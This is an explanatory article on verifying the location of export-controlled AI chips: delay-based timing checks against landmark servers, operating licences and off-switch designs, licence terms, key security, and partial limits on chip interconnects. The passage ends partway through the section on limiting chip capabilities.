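# Shutdown or Partial Limits: How to Respond When an AI Chip's Location Is Uncertain

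## Why the location of an AI chip can be in doubt

AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and since 2022 the United States has required exporters to get permission before sending such chips to certain countries or customers. The government grants permission on the assumption that a chip will stay at its declared location, but it has little means of checking this once the chip has left the exporter. Researchers, legislators and, more recently, chipmakers have therefore taken up the idea that a chip could supply evidence of its rough location over the internet. When that evidence is ambiguous or never arrives, someone must decide whether to disable the chip, restrict it, or leave it running during an investigation.

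### Export controls and the chips that escape them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the export rules. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the US government wanted to keep a technological lead over China and to hinder military uses of AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also cites concern about surveillance by adversary governments. The controls cover data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100, but not ordinary gaming cards.

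The export rules change often. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the United States forbids sales to China of the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell family, but allows sales of the H20 and the stronger H200 case by case. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the controls to more places. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), there are new licence requirements, with exceptions, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and a worldwide requirement for data centres that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. Whether a chip is lawful therefore depends on both the country it is in and who uses it.

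BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers. This is partly because of how chips are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes chips passing from the designer to server builders, then to a handful of large distributors, and then to many small resellers around the world. The designer and the server builder are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew that it meant to divert the chips. BIS is also short of money. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap.

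Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user its export authorisation does not allow. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man, accusing him of diverting servers worth more than $300 million to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases, transshipment in Southeast Asia and layered corporate ownership. Some of the sums it could document are small. Tom's Hardware gives $1.7 million for 56 chips in one set of institutional purchases, and $13.4 million for chips that moved through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025.

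Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are much larger and less precise. Ahead of a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, AI Frontiers reported a figure of 100,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions. The published study, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), treats smuggling on a significant scale as likely. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for the same year, equal to about 10% of China's capacity for training models, or 40% at the high end. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* instead adds up documented cases, which come to about 157,000 chips, though Epoch AI thinks some chips were probably counted twice, once where they were diverted and again where they were resold. Tom's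 Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

These numbers shouldn't be averaged because they measure different things (chips in one year, chips in known cases, shares of a national stock that nobody outside China can count). But all of them imply a trade of at least tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang once said there was no evidence of any diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted that claim with open sales of H100s in a Shenzhen market. By December 2026 Huang had acknowledged that some chips went to China, according to headlines listed with CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*.

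A recent study shows the limits of asking only where a chip is. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* describes how the nonprofit Unemployment Labs examined the published weights of Chinese AI models for traces of the random numbers that training starts from, which depend on the hardware. Six models that four Chinese companies have released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, and the method was right for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. But the traces identify only the type of chip, and a Blackwell in Malaysia leaves the same ones as a Blackwell in Shenzhen. The article mentions 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) extends this point to location checks in general, noting that a chip in Singapore may serve an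 American company or an intermediary with ties to China and have the same coordinates. He is right that a location check cannot replace checks on users, since it shows only whether the hardware has physically moved.

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating AI chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that cheap equipment can falsify GPS signals and that the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Methods that infer a position from internet addresses or nearby radio transmitters are also easy to spoof. The study favours delay-based location verification, which uses the time a chip's signed replies take to set an upper limit on its distance from trusted servers. This method relies on a physical limit, the maximum speed at which a signal can travel.

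The procedure begins by confirming the chip's identity through attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity or state, signed with a key held in the hardware. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with the secret key, and the landmark checks the signature. If the challenge is a fresh random number, an old answer cannot be reused, and a different machine near the landmark cannot answer for the chip without the key. The scheme therefore depends on the key staying secret. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is stored on the chip itself, and that removing it would take highly specialised tools.

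Much of the technology needed to verify a chip's location already exists. CNAS (2024) notes that Google uses a hardware-based method to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and that Nvidia's own tracking software relies on a certificate installed during manufacture. Brass and Aarne expect that Nvidia and AMD could add location checks to current chips with a firmware update.

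Next comes the timing. The landmark records when its challenge leaves and when the signed answer returns, so the scheme can use the landmark's clock and need not trust the chip's. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives

distance ≤ (200 × *t*) ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres.

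A reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark, and one after 40 ms puts it within 4,000 km. The formula gives only a maximum distance, because real traffic takes detours, waits in queues and passes through equipment that adds delay. A chip in the next building can take 40 ms to reply if the network is slow enough. Since these delays can only add time, the shortest of several replies gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance.

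Suppose an export licence places a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, receives a reply from the chip in 5 ms. The chip must then be within 500 km of Singapore. It is not in China, because the nearest Chinese territory is well over 1,500 km away. But Singapore and part of Sumatra are also within that range, so the reply does not establish that the chip is in Malaysia. A reply in 1 ms to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would establish this, because the chip would have to be within 100 km of the city.

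With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Adding landmarks helps only if at least one gets a reply fast enough to rule out the territory in doubt. If the reply to the Singapore landmark takes 40 ms, its circle reaches Malaysia, Thailand, much of India, Hong Kong and Shanghai. Adding a wide circle around Tokyo still leaves both Malaysia and China inside the overlap. The slow reply therefore doesn't confirm the claimed location or prove a different one.

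Brass and Aarne use real network measurements to compare two cases. In the first, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and the average one-way time between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 ms. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka. They judge it implausible that this chip is in China. Part of North Korea is within that distance, but they consider a North Korean connection that fast extremely unlikely. In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 ms, which raises the maximum distance to 4,848 km, so the chip could be in China or anywhere in Japan.

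The study treats these as one-way times, but ping tools normally report round trips. If these figures were round trips, the bounds would halve to about 467 km and 2,424 km, and the outcome would be the same in both cases.

The example also shows how to place landmarks. If the nearest restricted territory is *r* kilometres from a landmark, a reply must come back in under *r*/100 milliseconds to rule that territory out. For a landmark 1,000 km from the border, the limit is 10 ms. Brass and Aarne give three difficult pairs of places: Qingdao and Seoul, about 600 km apart; Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km; and Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, about 100 km. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond, including processing time.

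### Four results, two of them ambiguous

A check on the Kuala Lumpur chip can end in any of these ways:

| Result | What the landmarks record | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed in a permitted place | A signed reply reaches Kuala Lumpur in 1 ms | The chip is within 100 km of the city |
| Shown to be outside it | A signed reply reaches Taipei in 10 ms | The chip is within 1,000 km of Taipei and cannot be in Malaysia |
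| Too imprecise to tell | The fastest reply anywhere is 40 ms, to Singapore | Malaysia and southern China both remain possible |
| No reply | Nothing arrives | The check yields no information about location |

Timing can prove that a chip has left its licensed country only if the chip replies quickly to a landmark far from where it should be, as in the Taipei row. Even then, the reply may not show which country the chip is in, because the area within 1,000 km of Taipei includes Taiwan and the northern Philippines as well as the Chinese coast.

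Such proof will probably be rare. It needs a landmark near the chip's real position, and Brass and Aarne warn that the state could physically or electronically take over landmarks inside China. If all the landmarks are outside China, a diverted chip there will usually reply slowly or not at all. Lawful chips can do the same for ordinary reasons, which makes it hard to choose a response.

Routing is the most common of these reasons. Internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between networks, so it can take indirect routes. Brass and Aarne traced a packet from Moscow to a New York host through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travelled about 11,050 km, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. They also report an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which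 is around nine times as far away. By the formula above, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this measurement doesn't rule out any location. Routes also change without the customer's knowledge, so a chip that passed every check in March can become impossible to locate in April because two network operators ended an agreement.

A chip may also fail to respond for ordinary reasons. Data-centre firewalls commonly block unsolicited outside traffic, and a change of settings can accidentally cut off the landmarks. Machines go offline for maintenance, and some never return to service. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would permanently stop responding each year.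 Chips in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond either, so the method cannot locate them between export and installation, and Avellar and Grunewald note that it would miss a diversion in transit.

Chips at some lawful sites will never respond to location checks because the sites keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a bill to require location verification, suggests periodic on-site audits for these air-gapped data centres instead.

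Owners can also distort the result on purpose. Anyone who controls the network around a chip can slow its replies, which widens the region of possible locations. An owner with more resources may obtain faster connections than the ordinary internet traffic used to calibrate the system. AI Frontiers argues that slowing the replies would tend to reveal the tampering, since a region that spans half the globe is suspicious. The Seoul–Shanghai figure is a reason to be cautious about this argument, since an honest connection can look just as bad. Brass and Aarne think it would be very difficult to tell why confidence in an estimate is low.

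A better suggestion is to compare a chip with its own history. If a chip has answered a landmark in about the same time for months and its response time then jumps, the owner may have changed network provider or the chip may have been moved. In either case, the regulator has a date and a specific question to put to the owner.

### Accuracy, cost and the alternatives

Published accuracy figures for these methods vary widely. Brass and Aarne give a range from about 10 km to about 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the landmarks. They cite Ma and colleagues (2023), who brought the median error below 10 km with excellent landmark coverage. AI Frontiers refers to research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks.

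These systems mostly estimate a position from typical delays, which is weaker than establishing a hard bound. A system with a small median error can still be far off in the worst cases, and those are the cases an enforcement system will act on. Most of the academic work also assumes a cheater with modest motives, such as a cloud company saving money by moving customer data abroad, and Brass and Aarne do not think its results carry over to a determined smuggler.

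A stricter version of the bound allows for an adversary who sends signals by radio or satellite, which might travel at the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. No adversary can physically beat this bound, but it is 50% larger, so a 5 ms reply now allows 750 km. When Brass and Aarne tested this bound on real measurements, chips close to a landmark often failed to qualify, perhaps in more than 50% of cases. Whether such a failure counts as a false alarm, a check that treats a lawfully located chip as suspect, depends on whether the operator repeats the measurement, which takes a few seconds, or switches the chip off, which disables a lawful machine.

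The method can more dependably show that a chip is outside restricted countries than find it anywhere on Earth, because the first task is less demanding. Brass and Aarne think several dozen landmarks would suffice for this, spread thinly across the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe and more densely across East Asia and Eastern Europe. They expect even an imperfect check to deter companies that fear discovery, and probably those willing to cheat quietly. A hostile state that does not mind being caught would mainly face higher costs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the same bill as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, adds that a large data-centre project would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once.

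The cost is small by industry standards. Brass and Aarne estimate that setting up and running a scheme for several years would cost less than $1 million. Their rough figures are $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain it. For fifty servers over three years, that comes to between $375,000 and $1.1 million, so their estimate is about right, though slightly low at the top of the range. Avellar and Grunewald give higher costs for implementation at scale: under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They attribute these figures to Brass and Aarne, whose own total is lower. Even the higher estimate is less than one-twentieth of the value of the servers in the October arrest.

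Delay-based checks compare well with other ways of locating chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate both delay-based verification and on-site inspection as highly effective, but inspection is invasive and labour-intensive, while delay-based verification needs no access to the building. They rate video inspections as medium and checks of export paperwork as low. Inspections can also fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. A cryptographic challenge would have exposed the replicas, because a non-working server cannot sign a reply.

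Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar ranking. CSET's *Export Controls* summarises their finding that ping-based checks and physical inspections are the two best methods, that ping-based checks are more cost-effective, and that the strongest system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Avellar and Grunewald likewise want continuous timing checks first, with video or on-site visits when something looks wrong. They also propose a cheaper alternative to site visits, in which BIS or an accredited auditor would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. A chip that has left the country would be hard to deliver in time, and failure to deliver a selected chip would lead to further investigation or an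 on-site inspection.

The method is past the drawing board. Avellar and Grunewald report a working, if rudimentary, prototype for the H100.

### What Brass and Aarne would do about a doubtful chip

Brass and Aarne list four actions a regulator could take when a chip is not where it should be, when it is in a restricted region, or when nobody can accurately determine its location. Because the same four actions apply to all three conditions, a regulator could in principle treat a chip behind a misconfigured firewall the same way as one that timing measurements have placed outside its licensed country.

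The most drastic action is to disable the chip completely if it cannot verify its location. This is a form of region locking, which makes some or all of a chip's functions depend on a verified location. Brass and Aarne compare it to printer cartridges that work only in the region where the maker sold them. If the chip enforces the lock by itself, it may need a reliable internal clock to measure the time since it last passed a check. Brass and Aarne also mention the related option of refusing a chip an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission that it must hold to run.

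Region locking can also be partial. The chip keeps working but loses some capability until the owner shows that its activity is legitimate. One example, from Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2023), is a cut in interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data.

The two remaining actions don't affect how the chip operates. Regulators can focus their investigators on chips that report suspicious locations, which may be the scheme's most immediate benefit for an agency as stretched as BIS. They can also trace stolen or missing chips that are still in use. Tracing requires the most from the landmark network because the regulator starts with no idea where the chip is. It also works only if the chip keeps responding, so a regulator that completely disables a missing chip may lose the signal that could have led to it.

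Brass and Aarne do not rank the four and leave the engineering of region locks to other work. In their Shanghai example, where the chip might have been anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, they ask only for further investigation.

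## Shutting the chip down

Brass and Aarne leave open how a region lock would make a chip stop. The simplest way would be a command over the internet. Mobile networks already do something similar to stolen phones. Every phone sends a unique number when it registers, and the network rejects the phone if that number is on a list of stolen devices. A phone loses most of its use without a network, but being cut off from one would have little effect on an AI chip, which can train a model for months in a building with no outside connection.

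### Why designers avoid an "off" command

Whoever holds a diverted chip controls its network connection and has a strong reason to block an "off" command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that such a command cannot be sent reliably to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. It would work best on lawfully held chips, whose owners leave them connected.

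Most designs therefore let the chip run only while it holds a current permission, and the chip stops when the permission expires. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. Unplugging or shielding the chip no longer helps a smuggler, because it also blocks the next permission.

A chip that shuts down only on command will keep running if it never responds to a location check. If the chip instead needs permission to run, it will stop within a known time, whether it is in Shenzhen or behind a misconfigured firewall in Kuala Lumpur.

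### How an operating licence works

The permission is the operating licence, which is also the idea behind a bill that Representative Bill Foster has planned. It is a small file, separate from the export licence that let the chip leave the United States. In Petrie's 2025 design it works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it does no work.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it out, usually through the owner's own machines.
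3. An authoriser decides whether the chip may run. If so, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
4. The chip checks the signature against the authoriser's public key and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
5. If both are right, the chip adds the licensed amount to its allowance and starts work. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops until another licence arrives.

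The authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) argued that it should probably not be the chipmaker, which might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. The chipmaker could still distribute licences that a regulator had signed.

The nonce stops an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. He assumes a million chips, each with a thousand licence-checking circuits that each need a new licence twice a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences (he reports ten times as many), so the chance that a new nonce matches any old one is about 1 in 10²⁶.

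The chip needs only the authoriser's public key to check a signature, and that key isn't secret. A thief who takes the chip apart therefore finds nothing that would let him sign licences. But if the authoriser grants licences based on location checks, anyone who extracts the secret key used in those checks could obtain licences under a false location.

The allowance can be a limit on time, energy, calculations or data moved. Petrie chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is just under seven days of continuous running at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second. Counting cycles also means the chip doesn't need a trusted calendar clock, as it would if the licence had an expiry date.

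Petrie's 2024 design, called offline licensing, works without a live exchange. The regulator numbers the licences for each chip, and the chip accepts one only if it carries that chip's identity and a higher number than any licence the chip has already used. The regulator can issue several in advance, so the chip can keep running without a connection until they run out. But an owner could also hoard licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used its old licences before the regulator issues new ones. For chips with no secure memory to record used licences, he proposes a fresh random request at every boot, much as in the later design.

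### Where the location check comes in

This exchange contains no information about the chip's location. The authoriser can consider location when deciding on a renewal, or the chip can check its own position when it starts up.

At renewal, the authoriser would check the latest signal timings between the chip and the landmark servers before signing a new licence. In Petrie's 2024 design, by contrast, location is an optional field in the licence application, and the owner's statement is the regulator's only evidence of it. Petrie relies on unannounced inspections to reveal missing chips, and the regulator would then stop issuing licences for them. A delay-based check could replace the owner's statement without changing the licence itself.

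Air-gapped sites can use licences but can't easily use this check. An owner can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator and carry the signed licences back in. But nobody can time a message carried by hand, so the authoriser would have to rely on an inspection, or on trust, when signing licences for these sites.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes a security processor inside the chip that measures response times to trusted servers as the chip starts up. He says the servers must prove their identity cryptographically, because the owner of a private data centre could otherwise impersonate them and make the chip seem close to the real ones. He thinks the chip could then establish, to a limited degree, that it is in North America and not north-east Asia.

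A boot check happens only when the chip restarts, which may be months apart. The long interval matters less because nobody can ship a chip to another country without switching it off. The larger difference is who handles a doubtful result. An authoriser that receives a 40 ms reply can repeat the measurement, telephone the owner or sign a short-term licence, while a chip acting alone can only follow a rule written beforehand.

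*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that when a chip replies too slowly for the measurements to rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume that it is in one. That is a sensible reason to investigate, but shutting chips down automatically on that basis would also stop lawful chips on slow routes. The paper lists the rate of false positives as an open research question.

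### Five proposals, and how mature they are

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was current and, where the rules required a licence to operate, the chip's licence was up to date. The paper mentions two cases for withholding a licence, when the owner is found to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement and when the user refuses a legally required verification process. Neither case covers an owner who cooperates and still gets an imprecise result.

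They propose building up security in stages. A firmware update could put an early version of the licence on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Eventually, chips would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. They estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to reach adequate hardware security. This kind of licensing has commercial precedents, including Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features when the customer buys a licence.

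Petrie's offline licensing is the quickest of the detailed designs because it needs no new hardware on chips with three features:

- The chip verifies that its firmware carries the maker's signature.
- It blocks a return to older firmware.
- It has secure memory that keeps its contents without power.

Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment about a year. He thought this would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing.

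Such an update affects only chips whose owners install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require installation or make it a condition of easier export approval for later purchases. Neither measure would persuade someone who already holds smuggled chips to install the update, so most of the tens of thousands of chips estimated earlier to be in China would not get it.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to withstand physical tampering. Firmware relies on a few protected components, and defeating one of them may remove the restrictions on the whole chip. Petrie would instead scatter thousands of small security blocks across the silicon, each with its own nonce, licence check and allowance. Every block controls a simple function that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

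The blocks take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The main drawback is delay, because the blocks have to be built into a new generation of chips. Those chips would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the ones already in use. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a state that works on the chips openly as the more ambitious case. That case matters here because the government of a restricted country might well help unlock them.

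In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) tie shutdown most directly to location. A chip would measure delays to several landmarks and automatically deactivate or limit itself if it had moved to an unauthorised area. It would also need regular cryptographic authorisation, and would stop working if someone tampered with it or the authorisation expired. They say firmware updates could achieve this because the H100 already has suitable security features. Their rule is clear for a chip that has crossed a border, but it doesn't specify what should happen when the measurements are consistent with locations on both sides. They aim to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, alongside ordinary export controls, and don't claim perfect security.

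The most recent survey of these ideas, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is more cautious about readiness. It rates both hardware off-switches and remote disablement as requiring research and development, a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It gives a higher rating, "near-term", to software-based location checks and to licensing that builds on the security features of existing commercial chips. Ansari relied on published work, so a chipmaker may have made more progress in private. Still, two years after Petrie estimated that offline licensing could be running within a year, nobody had publicly demonstrated it on an AI chip.

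| Proposal | What stops the chip | New hardware? | State of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brass and Aarne: region lock | Nobody can verify its location | Not specified | A concept, with the engineering left to others |
| CNAS: operating licence | The licence lapses or the firmware is out of date | Not for an early version; a hardened module later | Example architecture; 18 months to 4 years for adequate hardware security |
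| Petrie (2024): offline licensing | The allowance runs out and no unused licence remains | No, if the chip has the three security features | Detailed design; estimate of under a year |
| Petrie (2025): embedded off-switches | The allowances in the security blocks run out | Yes, a new generation of chips | Circuit-level design; years from wide use |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*: location-dependent deactivation | The chip enters an unauthorised area, detects tampering or loses its authorisation | No, according to its authors | Outline |

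At the moment of shutdown, these designs are more alike than they may appear in the table. A chip under offline licensing stops computing but still sends a message that it needs a licence. A RAND design that Ansari describes cuts the chip to 1% of its performance when the licence expires, which would end serious AI work. In principle, either chip could keep answering landmarks, so a regulator could make a missing chip useless without giving up on tracing it.

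### How long a licence should last

A short licence limits how long a diverted chip keeps working. It also leaves lawful owners with little time if the renewal service fails.

Suppose that licences last *T* days, that each chip renews on the day its licence expires, and that these days are spread evenly across the fleet. When the authoriser stops renewing a diverted chip, the chip has anything from 0 to *T* days left, so on average it runs on for *T*/2 days. If the renewal service is down for *D* days, every chip whose licence expires in that time stops. The share is *D*/*T*, up to a maximum of 100%. For a five-day outage:

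| Licence term | Average time a diverted chip runs on | Lawful chips that stop | Work lost per 10,000 lawful chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 15 days | 17% | About 4,200 chip-days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 71% | About 17,900 chip-days |
| 1 day | Half a day | 100% | 45,000 chip-days |

The last column assumes that every stopped chip gets a new licence as soon as the service returns. Many chips under the seven-day licence stop only near the end of the outage, so the fleet loses less than two days of work per chip even though 71% of the chips stop.

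Under these assumptions, halving the licence term halves the time a diverted chip keeps running and doubles the share of lawful chips that an outage stops, up to all of them. But owners could renew before the last day, because in Petrie's 2025 design a valid licence adds to the existing allowance. If each chip topped up to seven days' running every two days, it would always have between five and seven days left. A five-day outage would then stop no lawful chips, and a diverted chip would keep running for six days on average. Both results are better than those of a 30-day licence that chips renew at expiry.

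Early renewal also helps with doubtful location checks. A lawful chip that failed a check would still have at least five days left on its licence, during which the authoriser could repeat the measurement or question the owner. However, each chip would need about 180 renewals a year, instead of 12 with monthly licences. If every renewal includes a location check, a chip on a poor connection will fail more often.

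Existing chips may have too little suitable memory for frequent licence renewal. One secure way to record a used licence is to change a bit that nobody can change back, and Petrie thinks current chips may have only tens or hundreds of such bits to spare. At one bit per licence, five years of licences would need 61 bits if renewed monthly, 261 if weekly, and more than 900 if every two days. He suggests giving each licence a larger allowance, but a diverted chip would then run for longer. A design with nonces avoids the problem because it needs no record of used licences.

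The average delay of half a term also depends on the licence staying valid while the chip is moved. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its current allowance when it powers down, so a smuggled chip would need another licence before doing any work. An owner with unused offline licences could load one at the destination. Otherwise the chip would have to apply for one, and a location check at that point could catch it immediately. The half-term delay applies in full where the licence has a fixed expiry date, or where the chip stays put and the authoriser withdraws permission because of who is using it. In every case, the delay is measured from when the authoriser decides to stop renewing. If it takes three months to notice that a chip has gone, the choice between a 7-day and a 30-day term matters much less.

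### Stolen keys, hijacked controls and outages

Anyone who obtains the authoriser's private key can sign unlimited licences, which makes the off-switch useless. Petrie proposes keeping keys in certified secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. He would also require several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence. His 2024 paper gives the example of requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators.

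The number of signatures a licence needs also determines who can shut chips down. Suppose three governments hold one key each. If a licence needs all three signatures, a thief must steal all three keys to forge one, but any one government can stop every chip by declining to sign. If one signature is enough, a thief needs only one key, and no government can stop a chip alone. If two signatures are needed, a thief must steal two keys, and two governments must refuse to sign to block a licence.

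This complicates a common answer to worries about American control, which is to require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip. Ansari mentions such proposals and notes that nobody has designed them in detail. In a licensing scheme, a chip stops when signatures fail to arrive, so a shutdown requires everyone's agreement only if any single signature can keep the chip running. That arrangement is the most exposed to theft. Ansari also found no prototype of shared cryptographic control over training runs, and lists how to handle a signatory who doesn't respond as an open question.

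Splitting the authoriser's key does not protect the chipmaker's key, which signs the firmware. Petrie warns that someone who stole that key, or had an accomplice inside the company, could produce firmware that looked genuine but ignored licences. He asks for outside auditors and rewards for researchers who report flaws.

Someone could also use the controls against lawful owners. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Semiconductor Engineering that verifying a chip's location adds no real new target for attackers, but that a power to shut chips down remotely could. The body in charge might act alone, even on inconsistent location data. If several parties share control to prevent that, outsiders may still find a way to use the mechanism. For these reasons, he said, proposals to restrict or disable chips based on their location remain controversial, while verification looks more feasible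 in the near term.

Operating licences partly answer this objection because they have no "off" message to forge. An attacker has to block renewals for longer than the chips' remaining allowance, which gives the operators time to notice. But if renewal depends on a location check, the landmark servers become a target too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that attackers could overwhelm these servers with traffic or falsify their timings. It proposes using many well-protected landmarks and repeated measurements. If many previously reliable chips failed at once, an authoriser could also treat this as a system fault until it had evidence otherwise.

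A shutdown scheme gives its operator leverage even if nobody abuses it. Kellerman calls remote disablement an enormous transfer of power to the United States and compares it with the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly. The aircraft depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States can withhold, although rumours of a hidden kill switch were false. An operating licence creates much the same dependence. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Nvidia, whose cooperation most of these designs would need, rejects kill switches altogether.

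Some failures could happen by accident or through a crude attack. If every copy of the signing key were destroyed, the chips would become permanently useless once their allowances ran out. Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several countries or regions, although each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. A design flaw in the security blocks could also stop lawful chips, but he expects the usual testing of chip components to control that risk.

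For network failures, he recommends licences that last for days, along with emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. This is hard to reconcile with his calculations elsewhere in the paper, which assume daily or even twice-daily licences. Longer licences also don't protect against a power cut, which resets every block's allowance to zero. The whole data centre would then need new licences at once, however recently the chips had renewed, and no chip could restart if the renewal service were also down. Offline licensing handles power cuts better because a chip loses only the licence it was using and can load the next one from its own memory.

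## Limiting what the chip can do

RAND's design, which cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, is close to a shutdown. A milder limit would leave the chip useful for some jobs, depending on what the regulator restricts. A company training a leading AI model joins tens of thousands of chips, sometimes more than 100,000, into one cluster whose parts constantly exchange data, while a hospital running a small model to read scans may need only one chip. Most proposals for partial limits rely on this difference by making chips worse at working together without reducing what each chip can do alone.

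### Four things to limit

The bluntest option is to lower the compute rate, for example by slowing the chip's clock. Every function still works, but heavy calculations take longer. A chip at half speed does roughly half the work, so a smuggler can make up the loss by getting twice as many chips. At 1% speed, he would need a hundred times as many, but the hospital's chip would also be almost useless.

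Cutting interconnect bandwidth is more selective, because it slows only work that chips share. An AI chip usually has fast direct links to other chips in the same server (Nvidia calls its version NVLink), a network connection to other servers, and a PCIe connection to the server's ordinary processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that if only the direct links are limited, data could still reach another chip over PCIe and through the ordinary processor, though more slowly. It suggests adding delay to the PCIe connection as a deterrent.

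Regulators could instead cap the number of chips that can work together. A chip with a cap of eight would exchange data at full speed with up to seven others and block any further connections. Its owner could still run fairly large models and train small ones.

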